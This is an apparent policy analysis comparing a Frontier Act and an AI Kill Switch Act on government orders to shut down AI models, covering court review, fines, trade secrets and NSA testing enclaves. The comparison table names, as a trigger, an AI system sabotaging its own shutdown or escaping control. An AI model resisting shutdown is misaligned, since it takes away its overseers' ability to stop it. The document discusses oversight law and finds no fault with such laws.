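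The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to shut down their systems. The homeland security secretary, acting through CISA, could order a shutdown or a milder step after a serious incident. The director of national intelligence would be consulted but would not make the decision.

| | Frontier Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from listed causes | An incident outside testing, such as a loss of control or a system sabotaging its own shutdown |
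| Time limit | 45 days for a provisional order and 90 for a final one, which the secretary can renew | None |
| Court review | Final orders only, except for constitutional claims | Any order, if the developer files within 60 days |
| Report to Congress | Within three days | Required, but with no deadline |
| Maximum fine for defying an order | $10 million a day | $20 million a day |

The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not have applied to the June order against Anthropic, because researchers getting past a model's safeguards is not one of the incidents it lists. Under the Frontier Act, Commerce would have had to show a risk of disaster, and would normally have had to warn Anthropic and let it fix the problem first. Congress would have received a copy of the order within three days.

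But Anthropic might not have reached a judge. The Frontier Act mostly keeps courts from reviewing a provisional order until the secretary issues a final one, and a provisional order can last 45 days. The June order lasted 18 days. The company could have asked for a hearing, but the secretary would have had up to 30 days to decide. This delay is a serious weakness because a model may be out of date within months. Allowing a judge to review provisional orders within a few days would fix it.

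The Frontier Act would protect developers best by barring all officials, including the president, from using any other power to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over an order that broke this rule, and the order would be unenforceable. Officials might still avoid the rule by citing a different reason, such as ordinary export policy or a supply-chain risk. A court would then have to decide whether catastrophic risk was a substantial part of their reasoning.

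Neither bill does much about the government using or copying a model. The Frontier Act excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, so the NSA's own hacking would not count. It would also let Commerce and the attorney general see the verifiers' supporting materials, but protection for trade secrets would depend on later regulations. The AI Kill Switch Act would require a developer to preserve its weights after an order and allow on-site inspections, but not to hand the weights over.

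### Purpose limits, separate staff and scarce expertise

A statute could fill this gap by letting agencies use models and test results only to carry out evaluations, repair flaws and warn those at risk, unless the developer agreed to other uses. It would need to forbid unauthorised use as well as disclosure, because the Trade Secrets Act covers only disclosure. It could also let a judge see classified evidence in private, so that secrecy did not automatically defeat a developer's claim.

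Separate staff would make such a limit easier to enforce. If testers never worked on operations, an inspector who found an operational hacker's account on a test system would know something was wrong. The objection is that separating staff would waste scarce expertise, because many of the people best able to test a model already attack networks for the NSA. Keeping testers out of operations would also make the job less attractive and, over time, leave them with outdated skills. A new civilian laboratory would have to recruit from the same small group.

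This is a convincing objection to complete separation, but the government could separate the material instead of the people. NSA hackers could write the questions and interpret the results, while the model stayed in an enclave that they could not use for anything else. An enclave runs a test only after both sides approve it, and the government could require CAISI's approval too. CAISI staff would need security clearances to read the questions, and they could reject any that looked like a real operation.
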